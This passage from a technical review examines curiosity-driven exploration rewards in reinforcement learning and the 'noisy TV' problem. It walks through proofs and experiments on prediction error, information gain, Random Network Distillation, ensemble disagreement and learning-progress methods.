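Viteri and colleagues then imagine a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. When the agent starts the machine, it permanently chooses one of two modes, inspecting or playing. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays off. If it plays, the display stays on and shows a digit that the agent controls with its buttons and a color that depends on a fair coin flip. The agent knows exactly how the display works, so it has nothing to learn from it. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

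An agent that inspected can imitate the history of one that played by copying down what the alarm did and flipping coins for the colors, but an agent that played can't always reproduce what inspection would have shown. Suppose an agent has played for a million steps and the alarm hasn't rung. The alarm may never ring, or it may ring later, and the history so far has the same distribution in both cases. Any decoder must therefore give each answer with the same probability in both worlds, even though inspection would have given opposite answers, so it will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. If the agent inspects with probability s, the error is exactly (1 − s)/2, however long it waits.

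Several well-known rewards make the agent skip the inspection:

- **Count-based bonuses** pay 1/√(n + 1) for an observation that the agent has already seen n times. After an inspection almost every observation is the same blank, while the display keeps supplying different ones. Over 10,000 steps, an inspecting agent earns at most 202, and an agent that plays and keeps pressing one button earns at least 278. For every horizon of 64 steps or more, all the best policies skip the inspection.
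- **Surprisal** doesn't separate the modes at startup, when either choice yields 2 bits on average. After that, each flip of the display's color is worth another bit. The best policies are exactly those that never inspect, whatever the discount factor, the number below 1 by which each later step counts for less.
- **Empowerment** measures how much influence the agent's actions have on a later observation. The buttons control the digit on the display, which is worth 1 bit each time, and after an inspection they control nothing. Again the best policies never inspect, both under discounting and for the long-run average.

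Orseau and colleagues had already described the failure of surprisal. Count-based bonuses and empowerment fail for related reasons. Count-based bonuses reward variety and empowerment rewards control, but here neither variety nor control helps the agent learn about the alarm.

Three other objectives fail in small worlds built as counterexamples, where one action reveals a hidden bit. A reward for visiting states as evenly as possible leads the agent to pick a random state and stay there. The maximum occupancy principle, which rewards varied actions and outcomes, leads the agent to read the bit only a third of the time. DIAYN, which trains distinguishable skills, leads it to read the bit at most half the time. With two skills, the final state has to show which skill was used, so only one skill can include reading the bit.

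### Information gain and the alarm

Rewards for information gain make the agent inspect, under every discount factor and every finite horizon. But the advantage shrinks as the horizon grows. The agent's prior gives a probability of 1/2 to an alarm that never rings, 1/4 to one that rings at the first opportunity, 1/8 to the second, and so on. The total expected gain in bits is then:

| Point in time | After inspecting | After playing |
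|---|---|---|
| Startup | 1 | 0 |
| First chance to ring | 1.5 | 0.81 |
| Third chance | 1.875 | 1.59 |
| Tenth chance | 1.999 | 1.993 |
| No time limit | 2 | 2 |

The entropy of this prior is 2 bits, so both columns rise to the limit proved above. Over an unlimited horizon without discounting, every policy earns 2 bits, so the objective no longer favours inspecting. Even at the tenth chance, the difference is only 0.006 bits, which an agent that estimates its returns from experience could easily miss.

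Whether the playing agent has missed anything depends on the standard. After ten silent chances, it gives a later alarm a probability of about 0.1%, and most people would say it has practically learned the answer. By the decoder test, its error is still one half, because the test measures error in the worst possible world, and there is always a world where the alarm rings later. The decoder test is stricter, and it makes sense if a late alarm would be a disaster or if nobody trusts the prior.

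Discounting restores the preference for inspecting here, but in other cases it can make the agent learn less. Suppose one irreversible choice reveals a single bit immediately, and another reveals that bit and three more, all after three steps. With a discount factor of 0.5, the immediate bit is worth 1 and the four delayed bits are worth 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5. The discounting agent therefore takes the single bit and never learns the other three.

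### Four bits at once, or three in stages

Orseau and colleagues had also proposed rewarding the agent for how far its beliefs move. The absolute reward adds up the changes in the probabilities of all the worlds, and the Hellinger reward adds up the squared changes in their square roots. Both make the agent inspect the alarm. Viteri and colleagues then test them on sixteen equally likely worlds, each labelled by four bits. One opening action reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three of them, one per step, and the fourth never. Without discounting, the totals are:

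| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain (bits) | 4 | 3 |
| Brier (squared change in beliefs) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3.00 |

The absolute reward for one observation can never exceed 2, however much the agent learns, while each halving of the possibilities gives a reward of 1. An agent with this reward therefore gets more by learning slowly, even if it learns less. The Hellinger reward has the same flaw, and with either reward the agent still prefers the three bits at any discount factor of 0.9 or above. Information gain and the Brier reward avoid this flaw because their expected totals depend only on the agent's final beliefs.

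This doesn't contradict the proof by Orseau and colleagues that their agents learn about actions they don't take. Once the agent has chosen the three bits, no remaining action would reveal the fourth, so it makes no wrong predictions about any action it can still take.

### When the information reward works

Viteri and colleagues prove that information gain always rewards better exploration if the number of possible worlds is finite. The theorem also requires finite sets of actions and observations, a prior that gives every world a positive probability, and an undiscounted total reward. Under these conditions, a policy that strictly dominates another receives strictly more reward. If some policy dominates all the others, the policies with the highest reward are exactly those that dominate all the others. The theorem also covers the Brier reward and any other reward whose expected total is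 the increase in a continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's beliefs.

The proof has two steps. First, if two histories earn nearly the same total and one contains everything in the other, a decoder can rebuild the richer history from the poorer one with a small average error. Second, if every world has a prior probability of at least a, an average error of ε means an error of at most ε/a in any single world. With sixteen equally likely worlds, an average error of 0.001 means an error of at most 0.016 in any one of them. The second step fails for the alarm because the prior probabilities of later and later alarms have no positive minimum.

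The theorem extends to some infinite classes if the prior has finite entropy and the class is compact, which roughly means that it contains the limits of its own sequences. The class of alarm worlds is not compact. As the ringing time moves further into the future, the worlds approach one where inspection returns "yes" and the alarm never rings, but the class contains no such world.

For classes that the theorem doesn't cover, Viteri and colleagues construct a score directly from decoder errors and prove that it rewards every strict improvement. But no algorithm can compute this score for every policy. For example, a policy could run some program in the background and press a "reveal" button only if the program halts. Its score would be high if the program eventually halts and low if it never does, so an algorithm that could always compute the score could also solve the halting problem.

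They also tried finite versions of the score on 22 small classes of worlds, choosing policies for three steps and testing how well the resulting histories could imitate four-step ones. The version that minimizes average error did better than the Brier reward in 18 classes and worse in two. However, they designed these comparisons after looking at the cases, and an earlier benchmark with a different measure of success had produced five ties with Brier, five losses and no wins. They conclude that they have not established that the score works better in general. All their proofs concern policies that maximize a reward exactly, and they leave open whether a learning algorithm would find such policies, how to make the score tractable, and how to check that the assumed class of worlds is right.

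## Simulated agents captured by random noise

The ideal agents behind these proofs can't run on a computer, but an agent that gets its reward from prediction errors can, and the idea is older than the proofs. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described such an agent in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). One neural network, the world model, predicts what the agent will observe after each action, and another, the controller, chooses the actions. The controller's reward is the world model's error, so the controller learns to choose actions that make the error large while the model trains to make it small. Ideally, the controller finds something the model predicts badly, the model learns to predict it, and the controller moves on because it no longer gets a reward there.

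Rewarding a controller for its model's prediction errors only works if those errors shrink. Schmidhuber's second paper, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), pointed out that they won't shrink where the world is random, so the controller will settle there. It proposed rewarding changes in the model's reliability instead, an early form of learning progress. Schmidhuber tested this in a world of 100 states, where some reactions were random and others fixed. The model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random. The comparison did not include an agent with the older reward, so it did not test whether noise would capture one.

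The television example came later. An early version appears in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), which describes one agent that always stays in the dark and another that sits in front of a screen of white noise. Neither learns anything, because the first sees nothing new and the second cannot compress any of the new data it sees.

### Predicting only what the agent's actions explain

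By the 2010s, agents were learning from camera images, and the problem got worse because images contain so much that doesn't matter. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model will predict the position of every leaf, so an agent that tries to predict pixels stays curious about the leaves forever.

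They sort whatever can change an agent's view into things the agent controls, things it can't control but that can affect it (such as a car with another driver), and things that do neither, like the leaves. A good prediction task would cover the first two and leave out the last. Their design, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, tries to learn this separation from the agent's own actions:

1. An encoder turns each view s into a list of 288 numbers, the features φ(s).
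2. An inverse model looks at the features before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took. Training on this guess shapes the encoder.
3. A forward model takes the features before the step, together with the action, and predicts the features after it.
4. The agent's intrinsic reward is the squared error of that prediction, multiplied by a constant:

r = (η/2) · ‖predicted φ(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

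The leaves don't help predict whether the agent turned left or right, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent them. If the encoder omits them, the forward model never has to predict them, and they produce no reward.

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a maze of nine rooms from the video game Doom, where the agent received a task reward only for finding a vest. From the farthest starting room, at least 350 steps away, an agent with the module learned to find the vest in 66% of runs. A version that predicted pixels never did, and neither did an agent without curiosity. (They ran each method three times, so 66% means two runs.)

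To test the effect of noise, they started the agent somewhat closer to the goal and replaced a fixed 40% of its view, about 700 of the 1,764 pixels, with static. The agent with the module still got a perfect score. The pixel version did much worse, although it had solved the same maze without the static.

That is good evidence that the features filter out irrelevant noise. It is weaker evidence about capture, because the static covered the same part of the view wherever the agent went and so added about the same error in every room. Unlike a television that stands in one place, it gave the agent no reason to prefer one room over another. The pixel version probably failed because the static masked the differences between familiar and unfamiliar rooms.

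### Fifty-four environments and no task reward

The following year, Burda, Edwards and colleagues at OpenAI and two universities removed the task reward altogether. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), they trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because an agent can score well in some games just by trying to stay alive. They used the game score only to measure the agents' performance.

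The agents predicted features of the next view, and the team compared several ways of getting those features. Curious agents outscored randomly acting ones in 75% of the Atari games when the features came from an inverse model, as in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, and in 70% when they came from a network whose random weights were never trained. Over most of the training period, the figures were 71% and 67%. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere.

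In some games, the curious agents did worse than even random button-pressing, but it is surprising that they scored at all. Burda and colleagues explain this with the game Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. The more bricks the agent hits, the more complicated the remaining pattern gets and the harder it is to predict. When the agent runs out of lives, the full wall comes back, which the agent has seen many times. So it keeps the ball in play and collects points by doing so. Game designers tend to put new things where a successful player will find them, so a curiosity reward suits games well. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels.

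Burda and colleagues saw no capture by noise in any of the games, so they built an environment to produce it.

### The maze with a television

The experiment used a 3D maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. Reaching the goal earned a task reward of 1. Agents with only this reward did not find the goal in any trial, while agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

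Then the team added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both inverse-model features and random features. After long enough training, some agents still reached the goal consistently.

Random features failed to filter out the television because nothing in them depends on what matters to the agent. Inverse-model features failed because they remove only noise that is unrelated to the agent's actions, and here the agent produces the noise by changing the channel. The easiest way to recognize that the agent pressed the channel button is to notice that the picture has changed, so the features have to differ from one channel to another. The forward model then has to predict which channel comes next, which it can't do.

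Burda and colleagues do not explain why some agents recovered, but the task reward is one likely reason. An agent that reaches the goal a few times by chance has a reward to compete with the television, and the pull of the goal grows as the agent gets better at finding it. An agent rewarded only for curiosity would have no competing reward, so the recovery is weak evidence that capture wears off by itself.

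### When the world only looks random

Burda and colleagues add that an agent can also get stuck like this in a world that isn't random, if its learning algorithm is poor, its model is too simple or it sees only part of the world.

Suppose a lamp switches between on and off every ten steps, with no randomness. An agent that sees only the current image can't tell how long ago the last switch was, so its best forecast gives a switch a probability of 1/10 at every step. Its expected surprisal is 0.47 bits per step, however long it watches. Burda and colleagues gave their agents the last four frames to reduce this kind of problem in the games. With four frames, the lamp would still produce an average surprisal of about 0.41 bits per step, because the agent can rule out a switch only just after it has seen one. An agent that remembered the last ten steps could predict every switch, so the lamp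 would not attract it.

Schmidhuber (2019) notes in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* that the controller in his own early design might likewise fixate on places where the model's errors stay high, either because of randomness or because the model lacks the computing capacity to do better. The controller can't distinguish these cases by the size of the error alone. This makes noisy televisions a more practical worry than they first appear, because real environments may contain few sources of pure static but do contain plenty that a given network can't predict.

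### Three agents that differ only in their objective

In the experiments so far, agents with different rewards often had different networks too, which makes it hard to attribute differences in their behavior to the objective alone. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) provides a cleaner comparison through browser demonstrations of idealized agents in small grid worlds. Three knowledge-seeking agents use the same planner, which looks six steps ahead, and differ only in the quantity they maximize. The Shannon agent is the entropy-seeking agent from the proofs above, and the Kullback–Leibler agent is the information-seeking one. The Square agent, like the Shannon agent, prefers improbable observations, but it maximizes −ξ(e), where ξ(e) is the probability it gave to what it then saw, so its reward never exceeds zero.

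In the demonstration called "Hooked on noise", the agents start in a maze beside a tile that shows random symbols from a large alphabet. With 256 equally likely symbols, for example, each observation would give the Shannon agent a reward of 8 bits. The Square agent would get −0.004, compared with −1 for an observation it was certain of. Nothing else in the maze rewards either agent as much, so both stay and watch the tile. The Kullback–Leibler agent leaves and explores the maze as usual, because the symbols don't change its beliefs.

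This agrees with the theory, and since everything else is equal, the objective must be the cause. But the information-seeker has nothing to learn about the tile, which makes the demonstration easy for it in one respect.

Aslanides also ran the agents without the noisy tile. The maze still contained one random thing, a dispenser that pays out 75% of the time when the agent stands on it. The table shows how much of the maze the agents had visited after 200 steps, in percent, averaged over 50 runs (with standard deviations):

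| Agent | Knows the maze but not where the dispenser is | Has to learn about every tile |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) explains the first column. An agent that knows the maze has nothing left to learn once it has found the dispenser. But the payouts are still uncertain and are worth 0.81 bits of surprisal each time, so the Shannon and Square agents stay at the dispenser. The Kullback–Leibler agent values every action at zero, so it wanders at random and happens to reach a few more tiles. Its lead of 11 points is only a little over two standard errors.

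When the agents have to learn about every tile, the information-seeker has a reason to visit them all, and its lead is much clearer. The planner, as well as noise, may have contributed to the Shannon agent's poor performance. The planner needs an upper limit on the reward to scale its estimates, but surprisal has no upper limit, so the programmers had to pick one arbitrarily.

### Random Network Distillation

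Exact Bayesian updating is out of reach for an agent that learns from video. Part of the OpenAI team therefore looked for a prediction task that would have no randomness in it. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start from a list of reasons why a prediction error can be large:

1. The predictor has seen few similar examples.
2. The thing to be predicted is random.
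3. The predictor lacks necessary information, or is too simple to represent the answer.
4. The training procedure fails to find a good predictor, although one exists.

Only the first is a reason to explore. Their method uses a frozen neural network with random weights, called the target, to turn each image the agent sees into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, learns to produce the same numbers from the same image. The predictor's squared error is the agent's intrinsic reward.

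The target always gives the same output for the same image, so the second reason no longer applies. The predictor receives the same input as the target, and the designers can make the predictor large enough to represent the target, so the third reason does not apply either. In the lamp example, the agent no longer has to predict when the lamp will switch, only what the target outputs for an image with the lamp on and for one with the lamp off, and it soon learns both.

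A television with thirty channels should lose its appeal in the same way. A forward model can never say which channel comes next, so its error never goes away. The predictor only has to recognize the channel that is already on the screen, and after 3,000 presses of the button it has seen each one about a hundred times. (The random features in the large-scale study did not have this advantage, because there the agent still had to predict them one step ahead.)

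The first and last reasons remain. Because of the last, the agent may still be drawn to images that are merely hard to fit. The whole method relies on the first, but it also means that noise can still attract the agent. A screen of true static never shows the same image twice, so in a sense every frame is new. The static will stop attracting the agent only if the predictor, after seeing a lot of it, does well on static in general, which the method does not guarantee.

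The opposite failure would occur if the predictor learned to copy the target perfectly on every possible image. The reward would then vanish everywhere, including in places the agent had never visited. Burda and colleagues checked for this with handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and another digit, then measured its error on new images of the other digit. The error fell as that digit's share of the training data rose, so the predictor had not learned to copy the target on every image, and its error tracked familiarity.

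Their main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. Without any task reward, agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, and in one run they found 21. When the task reward was added, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. In 2018 this was the first method to beat the average human score on the game without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. But Montezuma's Revenge is hard because its rewards are rare, and success there does not test resistance to noise.

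### Noise in the world and noise on a button

The static in the Doom maze was there whatever the agent did, while the television in the nine-room maze changed channels when the agent pressed a button. Hou and colleagues call the first state noise and the second action-triggered noise. Both attract an agent rewarded for raw prediction error if the noise is stronger in some places, or after some actions, than others.

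The Intrinsic Curiosity Module's features can leave out state noise, which reveals nothing about which action the agent took, but they capture action-triggered noise because it carries information about the action. This explains how the module could pass its test in 2017 and features of the same kind could fail a year later. Action-triggered noise can also be harder to escape. An agent may wander out of a room with a flickering screen, but if it carries a remote control that works anywhere, it can trigger the noise in every room.

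Random Network Distillation doesn't use the agent's actions, so its exploration reward depends on how varied the images are, regardless of who triggers them. The reward for watching a television with thirty channels should fade even if the channels change by themselves, but the reward for watching static may persist no matter who switches it on.

Researchers have since tried many rewards designed to resist both kinds, but Hou and colleagues still described the problem as open in 2025. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that changes to the agent probably can't solve it. Even an agent rewarded for control may fixate on a switch that has many settings. The paper suggests giving agents a limited supply of energy, since people who love video games eventually stop to eat. When the supply runs low, the agent's movements become unreliable or some of its actions stop working,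 so it has to look for more.

The claim that every information-based reward has this problem seems too strong, because the Kullback–Leibler agent had no energy budget and still left its noisy tile. The claim is more plausible for agents that must estimate their information gain with a neural network. Even for those agents, an energy budget mostly limits the length of each visit, because the agent will return to the television after every meal if it is still the most rewarding thing in the maze.

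## Experiments with rewards designed to ignore noise

Most researchers have tried to change the reward itself, so that watching the television stops paying. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, explain why this is hard, using the same split of a model's expected squared error that Cohn and colleagues used to choose training data:

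expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

An exploring agent should look for variance, the part of its prediction error that shrinks with more data. But it observes only the total error, which can also be large because the world is random (noise) or the model is too simple (bias).

Suppose a building contains a screen of static, a display that runs through a code too complicated for the agent's network, and a room the agent has never entered. Here are some invented errors for the three, and the rewards that four designs would pay if they could estimate everything perfectly:

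| Place | Noise | Bias² | Variance | Raw error | Error minus noise | Disagreement between models | Error minus the lowest the network can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| New room | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An agent rewarded for raw prediction error goes to the static. Subtracting the noise from that error sends it to the code, which it can't learn, and the other two designs send it to the new room. Real agents run into problems because they have to estimate these rewards while they are still learning.

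### Disagreement within an ensemble

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, go straight for the variance. Their agent trains five models to predict features of the next observation. The models start from different random weights, and each trains on its own random sample of the agent's experience. The reward for taking action a in state x is the average squared distance of the five predictions from their mean:

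r = (1/5) Σ ‖f_k(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²

In a familiar place, all five models have learned to predict the outcome, so they agree. In a new place, they disagree because their predictions are wrong in different ways. Where the outcome is random, each model's prediction moves towards the average outcome, so the models also come to agree. For example, a fair coin flip could set a pixel to 0 or 1, with each of the five models predicting the average of its own 100 flips. Their squared error would stay at about 0.25, but their expected disagreement would be only 0.002.

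The formula doesn't contain the next observation, so the agent can compute the reward before it acts. A program can also differentiate the reward to find which changes to the action would raise it. For short tasks, this can replace learning by trial and error.

Pathak and colleagues first tested the idea on handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, and an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Prediction error stayed higher for the 1s, while disagreement fell to almost zero for both. In the maze with the television and remote control, agents rewarded for disagreement did about as well as agents rewarded for prediction error when the television was absent, and better when it was present. Rewarding disagreement also worked better than earlier methods in Atari games that randomly repeated the agent's previous action.

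They then tested a real robot arm with three objects on a table. After 700 interactions, the arm touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its actions. An arm moving at random did so in 17%, and one rewarded for prediction error in 1%. The first arm learned by differentiating its reward, while the arm rewarded for prediction error learned by ordinary trial and error, so comparing these two doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

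Ensembles need many more parameters than a single prediction model. In the experiments of *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the ensemble had 26.47 million and a single model had 2.65 million. Ensembles can also fail to ignore noise. In *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2022), Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues gave agents in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders an extra button that replaced the next frame with a random photograph. The ensemble agent had coped with a simpler source of noise in a small grid world, but it got stuck on the photographs. In Mario, it did even worse with random pixels.

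Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that the ensemble's estimate becomes unreliable when a trap contains too many novel states. This seems plausible because the argument about averaging assumes that the models have seen similar inputs many times. Each new picture on the screen is also the input for the next prediction, and the five networks may well extrapolate differently from an unfamiliar picture.

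### Subtracting the predicted noise

The alternative that Mavor-Parker and colleagues propose is the aleatoric mapping agent, which needs only one network. For each pixel of the next image, the network predicts a mean μ and a variance v. The reward is the squared error minus the predicted variance:

r = ‖s′ − μ‖² − η Σ v

The network trains by minimizing this quantity for each pixel:

(s′ − μ)² / v + λ log v

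A high v reduces the penalty for errors but increases the second term. The designer chooses λ, which sets the weight of the second term, and η, which sets how much of the predicted variance to subtract.

For a given average squared error, setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives

v = (average squared error) / λ

If λ and η are both 1 and the variance output v has learned to match the average squared error, the average reward is zero, as it should be for static. With λ = 0.1, the best v is ten times the average squared error, which makes almost every reward negative.

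In grid worlds of four and six rooms, one otherwise useless action filled about half of the agent's view with random values. The aleatoric mapping agent explored almost as well with this action available as without it. An agent rewarded for raw prediction error barely explored when the action was available, and Random Network Distillation, which rewards unfamiliar images, also did badly. In Mario and Space Invaders, the aleatoric mapping agent beat every alternative when the photograph button was present, but Random Network Distillation and inverse-model features did better than it without the button.

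The grid-world success depended on λ. With η at 1, the number of new states that the agent visited was:

| λ | Without the television | With the television |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 92 |
| 1 | 85 | 5 |
| 10 | 44 | 3 |

At the natural setting, λ = 1, the agent got stuck on the television. Mavor-Parker and colleagues explain that the grid observations are mostly empty, which biases the network against predicting uncertainty, so they set λ to 0.1 and clipped negative rewards to zero. The fix is reasonable, but they tuned their agents both with and without the television, which a designer can't do without knowing what noise to expect. Results in Mario were less sensitive to the settings.

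They also found a noisy-TV problem that occurred naturally in the Atari game Bank Heist. In the game, a getaway car drives through mazes and robs banks, which move to random places whenever the car leaves one maze and enters another. An agent with inverse-model features kept going in and out while dropping dynamite, since it could predict neither the explosions nor the banks' new positions. The 2021 version of the paper adds that this raised the agent's game score, because banks sometimes reappeared right on top of the car. The score was therefore a misleading measure of exploration, since it rose while the agent covered less and less of the maze.

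Adding the variance prediction to the same features got the agent out of the trap. A version that worked on raw pixels learned to avoid police chases by not robbing banks, which let it explore for very long episodes. Two of its five runs covered the maze well, two covered it extremely well, and one stopped exploring.

### Rewarding improvement

Neither disagreement nor predicted variance measures whether the model is improving. Schmidhuber's second paper of 1991 proposed rewarding that improvement, but it can be measured in many ways. *The Curious U*, a 2025 review of theories of human curiosity, notes that learning-progress theory still has no standard definition of progress.

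The simplest version, one-step improvement, rewards the agent by how much the model's error on an observation falls after the model trains on it. As with the coin tosses earlier, the agent keeps getting a small reward for noise.

*Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) argues that the usual formula, which keeps the sign of the change in prediction error, may be suboptimal, and that agents should use the size of the change, whether errors fall or rise. An agent would then also get a reward where its predictions are getting worse, for instance because something has changed and it needs to relearn. However, random changes caused by noise cancel out only if they keep their signs. An agent that used absolute values would first have to average its errors over many observations, or it would again be rewarded for watching the television.

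### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues avoid scoring an observation that the model has just trained on. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses two networks:

1. A prediction model forecasts the next observation from the current one and the action. The agent records ε, the logarithm of the mean squared error.
2. The agent stores the observation, the action and ε in a short queue, which held 100 entries in the maze experiment.
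3. At regular intervals, the prediction model trains on the agent's past experience. An error model trains on the queue, whose errors all come from before this update, so it learns what error the older prediction model would have been expected to make.
4. The reward for the next step is the error model's forecast minus the current model's actual error:

r = g(o, a) − ε

If an update halves the error in a corridor, the reward there is ln 2, or about 0.69, whether the error was large or small. For static, the old and new models are equally wrong, so the reward averages zero, although individual rewards still vary.

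In a version of the digit test where each 0 led to an identical copy of itself, the rewards for both kinds of digit reached zero after about 150 training steps. The aleatoric mapping agent's rewards took about 400 steps to reach zero, and until then they differed between the two kinds.

The maze had three rooms and 2,176 states that an agent could visit. In one condition, a wall in the middle room showed static. In another, standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Averaged over ten runs, agents with Learning Progress Monitoring visited 1,434 states with the static wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than with any other method. Without noise, the method was practically level with EDT, a bonus for observations unlike earlier ones. EDT reached 1,276 states, while Learning Progress Monitoring's overall average of 1,347.6 implies about 1,269 in that condition. Hou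 and colleagues write that Learning Progress Monitoring also visited the most states without noise, but these figures put EDT slightly ahead.

The price of ignoring noise is easier to see in a simulation of a car in a valley. The noisy version had an additional control that froze the car and showed random numbers. These are the percentages of the possible positions and speeds that agents reached, averaged over five runs:

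| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| EDT | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| EME (another bonus for dissimilar states) | 89.2 | 32.5 |
| Random Network Distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Aleatoric mapping agent | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Inverse-model features | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Noise reduced the performance of Learning Progress Monitoring the least, but four methods outperformed it in the version without noise. Its lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is also small compared with its standard deviation of 14.6 points.

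For the Atari tests, Hou and colleagues added two buttons that did nothing except show random photographs. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, came first in four of six comparisons and lost less than 5% of its score to the noise in each game. EME, the best method in the ordinary version of Space Invaders, lost its entire score when the noise was added. In Montezuma's Revenge, Learning Progress Monitoring began to score within 20 million steps, while Random Network Distillation needed 50 million. These are good results, but in most of the tests the noise came from a control that the agent could ignore without penalty. A task in which the agent could not avoid the noise, such as a robot having to pass a television to reach its work, would be harder.

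### Does the reward track information gain?

The paper's abstract calls the reward "a monotone indicator" of information gain, which suggests that more reward always means more information. The theorem is weaker. It says that

r ≥ IG / c

for some positive constant c, and that r and the information gain IG are zero together if the model's errors can distinguish its parameters. A lower bound and a shared zero don't put the cases in between in the right order.

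In the theorem, the reward r is the log-likelihood of the best-fitting model minus the prior average of the log-likelihoods, divided by c. Suppose c = 1 and one agent has two equally likely models. If the data turn out to be 22,000 times as probable under one model as under the other, the agent gains almost 1 bit of information and its reward is 5.0. Another agent has sixteen equally likely models, and the data are 55 times as probable under one of them as under each of the rest. It gains 2.4 bits, and its reward is 3.8. Both agents satisfy the theorem, even though the one that gained less information gets the larger reward.

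The theorem also describes a slightly different reward from the one in the experiments. The theorem's reward averages over a prior of possible models and scores them on the data used for learning. The algorithm averages the recent errors of a single earlier model and scores the current model on a new observation. The case for Learning Progress Monitoring therefore rests mostly on the experiments.

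### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from a more ambitious reward: after every update, the agent should receive the total fall in the model's error over everything it has ever visited. Computing that directly would mean going through the agent's whole history at every step. Without discounting, though, the sum collapses. An observation made at time t contributes

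(e_t − e_{t+1}) + (e_{t+1} − e_{t+2}) + … + (e_T − e_{T+1}) = e_t − e_{T+1}

where e_t is the model's error on that observation at time t. Only the error now and the error at the end of training remain. Nobody knows the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. The critic trains on the error that remains just after each update, and the reward is

r = current error − critic's estimate

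The older rewards can be written in the same form, with different estimates of the final error. Raw prediction error always sets the estimate to zero. One-step improvement uses the error after a single update, which is a noisy estimate.

The test world was a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The agent started on the random side, right at the border. After 35,000 steps, Bhaskara and Wang measured how well the model predicted the learnable half, averaged over five runs:

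| Reward | Final error | Late steps spent in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.114 | about 0% |
| Random Network Distillation on the images | 6.842 | 1.3% |
| Visit counts | 5.588 | 58.7% |
| One-step improvement | 2.939 | 32.2% |
| None (random moves) | 2.348 | 42.6% |
| Random Network Distillation on the position | 2.220 | 52.8% |
| Critic as a lookup table | 1.912 | 32.0% |
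| Critic as a neural network | 1.858 | 70.9% |
| True noise level supplied | 1.736 | 95.3% |

The simple form of learning progress did worse than no reward. Random movement does unusually well here because the learnable half is next to the start and there are no walls, and it would do much worse in a maze. Even so, this reward was meant to lead the agent away from noise, and it kept the agent on the noisy side for about two-thirds of its late steps.

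The neural critic performed nearly as well as the agent that knew the true noise level. The model's error fell below 3 after 13,400 steps with the neural critic, compared with 34,400 steps with one-step improvement.

Time spent in the learnable half doesn't explain every result in the table. The agent that counted visits spent more time there than the random agent but ended with more than twice the error. The agent with the lookup-table critic spent about as much time there as the one-step improvement agent but got a much better result. The order of the visits may matter, since the model trains on one observation at a time and can lose what it learned elsewhere.

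The noise was also easy for the critic to learn. A model that predicts 0.5 for every random pixel makes the same error on every random pattern, √200 × 0.5 ≈ 7.07, so the critic only has to learn a constant for the right half of the grid. Noise whose size changes from one visit to the next would be harder to learn. Bhaskara and Wang did not compare their method with ensembles, aleatoric mapping agents or Learning Progress Monitoring, and they leave tests on larger environments to future work.

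### Robots and language models

*Learning to See through Action* (Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to simulated robot arms that learn to see by moving. One network learns to compress and reconstruct camera images, and another predicts what the camera will show after each movement. All the curious arms except one received a reward for images that were hard to reconstruct. Adding the raw prediction error to this reward cut the final reconstruction error by 6.8%, but it also led to large, jerky movements, because their results are hard to predict.

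They then replaced the raw error e with its size relative to b, the error that another small network expected for that situation:

r = max(0, log e − log b)

The movements became smoother, and the reduction grew to 14.5%. When the researchers later added objects to the scene, an arm trained this way also moved them around more.

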